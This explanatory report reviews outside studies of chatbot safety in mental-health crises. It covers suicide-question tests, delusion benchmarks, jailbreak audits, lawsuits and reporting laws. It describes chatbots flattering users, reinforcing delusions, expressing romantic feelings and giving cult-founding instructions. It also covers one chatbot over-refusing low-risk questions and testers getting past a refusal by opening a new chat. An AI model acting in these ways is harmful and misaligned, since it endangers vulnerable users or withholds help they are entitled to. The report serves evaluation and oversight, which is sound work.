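Stamatis and colleagues give the clearest outside comparison of GPT-5 with the two versions that followed it. They took 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had rated for risk in an earlier study and asked each model every question 100 times. A grader checked whether each response answered the question directly. The comparison also includes Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work.

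| Clinicians' risk rating | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0% | 14% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| High | 34% | 79% | 56% | 0% |
| Medium | 62% | 69% | 66% | 18% |
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% |

Stamatis and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 answered high-risk questions directly more than twice as often as GPT-5, and that GPT-5.2 reversed only about half of that increase. This seems to contradict OpenAI's system card, in which GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly better than its predecessor on suicidal intent. But the two tests are not equivalent, because Stamatis and colleagues used the developer interface without a system prompt and did not test the Instant models specifically.

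Repeating each question many times can also make the results look more precise than they are. A hundred attempts accurately measure how a model responds to one question, but only five questions had a high rating. Nearly all of GPT-5.1's direct answers in the very-high group came from a single question.

A direct, kind reply may be exactly what a person needs when they have suicidal thoughts and want advice, as in one of the medium-risk questions. Ash almost never answered risky questions directly, but it also avoided 95 percent of the questions that clinicians considered very low risk. A company using this test to show that its chatbot is safe would need to report both results, because the second looks like over-intervention.

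*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages that showed particular behaviors, most of them harmful. They then had older and newer models write the replies again. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each kind of behavior. "Relational" behavior includes expressing romantic feelings for the user.

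| Behavior | Original replies | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2 | 50.3 | 15.6 |
| Relational | 67.0 | 36.0 | 11.1 |
| Sycophantic | 62.2 | 35.5 | about 21 |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7 | 6.7 | under 1 |

GPT-4o wrote about 64 percent of the original replies. When the researchers ran it again, it behaved much better, even though nobody had fixed it. The researchers had chosen the excerpts largely because the original replies were bad, so a second attempt by the same model was likely to look better. The rerun also lacked ChatGPT's memory and system prompt, which may have made the original replies worse.

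Tests built from an old model's failures can overstate how much a new model has improved. A company that compared GPT-5.4 with the recorded replies would report an 82 percent fall in delusional behavior, but the comparison with the rerun gives a fall of 69 percent, which is still large.

Some of that improvement only reversed an earlier decline. GPT-4 Turbo, which predates GPT-4o, showed delusional behavior in 32.3 percent of replies and was about as sycophantic as GPT-5.4. Newer and larger models were not consistently better in other model families either. Relational behavior was about twice as common in Claude Opus 4.7 (27.0 percent) as in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.6 percent).

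When the test included 350 more messages from earlier in the same conversations, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. The usual 20-message test may therefore make models look safer than they are for the people who talk to them longest.

The study has 18 participants, and its grader matched human judgments 77.9 percent of the time (kappa 0.566). Grants from OpenAI and Google partly funded it. But its main result for GPT models matches that of a simulation by Nicholls and colleagues, which 404 Media describes. They tested models at the start of a delusional conversation, after 50 turns and after all 116. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini did worst, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better. Because one study used real histories and the other a long simulation, the matching results are fairly good evidence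 that OpenAI's later models reinforce delusions less than GPT-4o did.

### Failures that an overall score hides

Sentio University's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* measures a kind tone separately from useful help. Its researchers sent 180 high-risk messages to six chatbots, and licensed clinicians scored five parts of each answer. ChatGPT had a perfect score for empathy but came near the bottom overall. It always encouraged people to seek help but seldom gave them a specific service to contact, and it named the danger in fewer than half of its replies. The study did not compare versions of the same chatbot, but a company that had just made its chatbot warmer could use the same scoring, since a single score could rise with empathy even if the chatbot gave out fewer phone numbers.

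Some dangerous plans sound harmless. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), which introduced a set of simulated conversations called psychosis-bench, contrasts two cases. In the first, a user treated the chatbot as a soulmate and spoke of joining it in its world. One model refused the role, identified a possible reference to self-harm and repeatedly sent the user to emergency help. In the second, a user described founding a cult as starting a commune or retreat. Every model did poorly, and one gave clear practical instructions.

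A safeguard can also disappear when the user opens a new chat. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested the Claude app in January and February 2026 with testers posing as 13- to 17-year-olds, although Anthropic restricts Claude to adults. Within a conversation, Claude responded strongly to signs of suicidal thoughts or psychosis, offering crisis services and continuing to direct testers to real-world help when they resisted. But when Claude refused to give detailed information about harmful substances to testers who had disclosed suicidal thoughts, they could then open a new chat and get it. This sometimes happened even with Claude's memory switched on.

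In March, Common Sense Media rated Claude's overall risk as moderate and advised teenagers not to use it for emotional support. Its test covered Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and later models may behave differently. Nepal and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September and found that it rarely repeated a referral after the user refused it, though they used the developer interface. The persistence that the March review praised may therefore have weakened, and a parent relying on that review would not know.

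### An audit of real conversations

Ash is unusual because Stamatis and colleagues could compare its test results with live use. They sampled 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data. An AI judge checked the conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. Clinical psychologists then read those that the judge flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had missed.

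The psychologists found three cases of self-harm in which the user had received no crisis resources, and no such cases of suicide risk. These three cases were 0.38 percent of the conversations that the AI judge had flagged. Ash's failure rates on the published tests were far higher. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that companies should monitor live use continuously instead of relying on a fixed set of tests.

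The recommendation is sensible, but the comparison exaggerates the gap. The researchers ran the published tests on Ash's model alone, whereas real users also had the classifier and its crisis banners. If both the classifier and the AI judge missed a conversation, nobody read it, which is why the researchers call their figure a lower bound. The audit also counted crisis resources without judging the quality of the replies, so a harmful reply with a banner above it would have passed.

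Slingshot AI has an interest in the result, but OpenAI and Anthropic also have an interest in their own figures from live use, and their users' messages are just as private. No outsider has published an audit of this kind for ChatGPT or Claude.

### Why outside and company results conflict

Outsiders often test a different product from the one people use. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their websites and through the developer interface (API). Scores through the API were 3.4 points higher on average.

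The gap was much larger on one sycophancy test, which presents a personal conflict twice, with right and wrong reversed, and checks whether the chatbot sides with the user both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse on the website, and a quick version of Gemini 3 scored 19 points worse. Haiku 4.5 had done best in Anthropic's own sycophancy stress test, but that test left out Claude's system prompt, so users of the app may not have received the full benefit of the model's lower sycophancy.

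Adding publicly circulating system prompts reduced the average absolute gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The researchers could not see how the companies route messages or process answers, and could not confirm that each pair of names referred to exactly the same model. Their questions were short and did not involve people in crisis.

In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tried to extract harmful content from four chatbots. They succeeded in 62 percent of attempts with ChatGPT's developer interface and in 38 percent with the app. They could not tell whether the app's safeguards or the choice of model had made the difference, because the app had mostly used a smaller model than the one they tested through the developer interface, and sometimes a more powerful one. Gemini's app was no safer than its developer interface, and a newer Gemini release showed no improvement.

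A careful clinical study needs time for ratings and peer review, so the company has often replaced the tested version before the results appear. A model can also change while keeping its name, as GPT-5 did between the two tests that Kirgis and colleagues compared. Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer run it alongside a newer one.

Outside testers also have to choose how the distressed user in a test talks. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticizes earlier designs for missing the gradual deterioration that matters most in psychosis, and adds scenarios in which the chatbot itself becomes the object of the delusion. Longer tests can produce odd conversations. In one run by Kirgis and colleagues, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then kept chatting from an ambulance and a hospital, and GPT-5 replied encouragingly throughout.

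Outsiders can't see live traffic, so they can't check a claim that bad answers fell by 65 percent in live use unless the company shares data. They can disprove a claim that a problem is gone, and they can check whether a new version does better than an old one on the same material.

Access also carries legal risk. Wang and colleagues warn that companies' terms of service may forbid automated use of their websites, even for research. Researchers must then either use the developer interface, which may behave differently from the website, or copy messages by hand, which limits the size of a study.

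### What the lawsuits allege

Plaintiffs in a lawsuit can obtain records that outside testers never see, such as internal messages and A/B test results. They also make confident accusations long before anyone has established the facts.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that GPT-4o's humanlike manner, constant validation and memory made him dependent on it, and that OpenAI cut its safety testing short to release the model ahead of a competitor. As Kirgis and colleagues note, the Raines also use the GPT-5 system card to argue that OpenAI's testing had been badly inadequate.

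The evidence in the filings is narrower than these allegations. The complaint quotes Adam's conversations with ChatGPT. In its answer, OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The quotations and OpenAI's count could both be accurate, since a chatbot can give a crisis number and still encourage someone's despair. Neither can show by itself whether a different personality would have changed the outcome.

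Many similar suits followed. On 1 December 2026, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* counted 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI in the city. In the newest, a father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to suicide. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports another case, in which a man alleges that a lack of safeguards worsened his delusions. Coordination lets a court deal with shared questions together and does not mean that it has found any of the claims true.

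Eight state attorneys general filed separate but largely identical suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and dependence. They also allege that the company rushed from one release to the next with too little safety testing.

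Test results could matter more in these suits than in private ones. A family has to connect the chatbot's answers to one person's injury, but a deception claim depends mainly on what the company knew and what it told the public. OpenAI could cite the regressions it disclosed in its system cards as evidence of candor. The states could ask why it released those models anyway, and whether parents who read its reassurances had any chance of finding the figures.

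### Inquiries and reporting laws

Governments have also asked companies for safety information, but few of their demands would let the public compare one version of a chatbot with the next.

| Measure | What it asks of companies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission orders | Explain to the agency how they test and monitor chatbots for harm, especially to minors | September 2025 |
| New York's companion law | Detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to a machine | In force November 2025 |
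| Letter from 42 attorneys general | Accept independent audits for sycophantic and delusional answers | December 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Follow a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and publish its details | In force January 2026 |
| California's SB 243, annual reports | Report the number of crisis referrals and the protocols for handling suicidal thoughts | From July 2027 |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | Meet safety duties for consumer chatbots | Introduced June 2026 |

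The Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer-protection agency in the United States, sent its orders to seven companies. They included Meta, xAI and Character.AI, which have published little about mental-health safety. Anthropic did not receive an order. The companies must answer the agency, which can later publish a report, but the orders do not require the companies to publish their test results.

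The attorneys general demanded safeguards against sycophancy and "delusional outputs", as Moore and colleagues mention. The attorneys general also asked in their letter that outside auditors be able to test systems before release, without retaliation, and publish their findings without the company's approval. This would remove several of the obstacles that outside testers describe, but the letter is not legally binding.

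California's SB 243 applies to "companion chatbots", which it defines partly by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. A friendly general chatbot with memory may well qualify. Under the law as enacted in 2025, companies must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts among users. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

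The number of crisis referrals, which companies must report from 2027, is a poor measure of safety. Suppose 1,000 users are at risk. One version of a chatbot refers 900 of them to a crisis service, along with 100 people who are not at risk. The next version refers 700 of the users at risk, along with 300 people who are not. The company would report 1,000 referrals for both versions, although the second missed three times as many people at risk and raised three times as many false alarms.

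An annual total also combines figures from every version a company released during the year. Neither SB 243 nor the New York law requires a company to repeat its safety tests after changing a chatbot's personality, or to publish how often the chatbot answers badly. A company could make its chatbot much more flattering in March, correct it in June and file a report that shows neither change.

Canada's bill would cover consumer chatbots directly and create an independent Digital Safety Commission. Steel and colleagues argue that regulators should judge the product people use, including the company's choice of model, and that companies should have to show that they comply. For a personality change, this would mean testing the new version with its real system prompt, memory and safeguards on, and retesting it when any of them changes.
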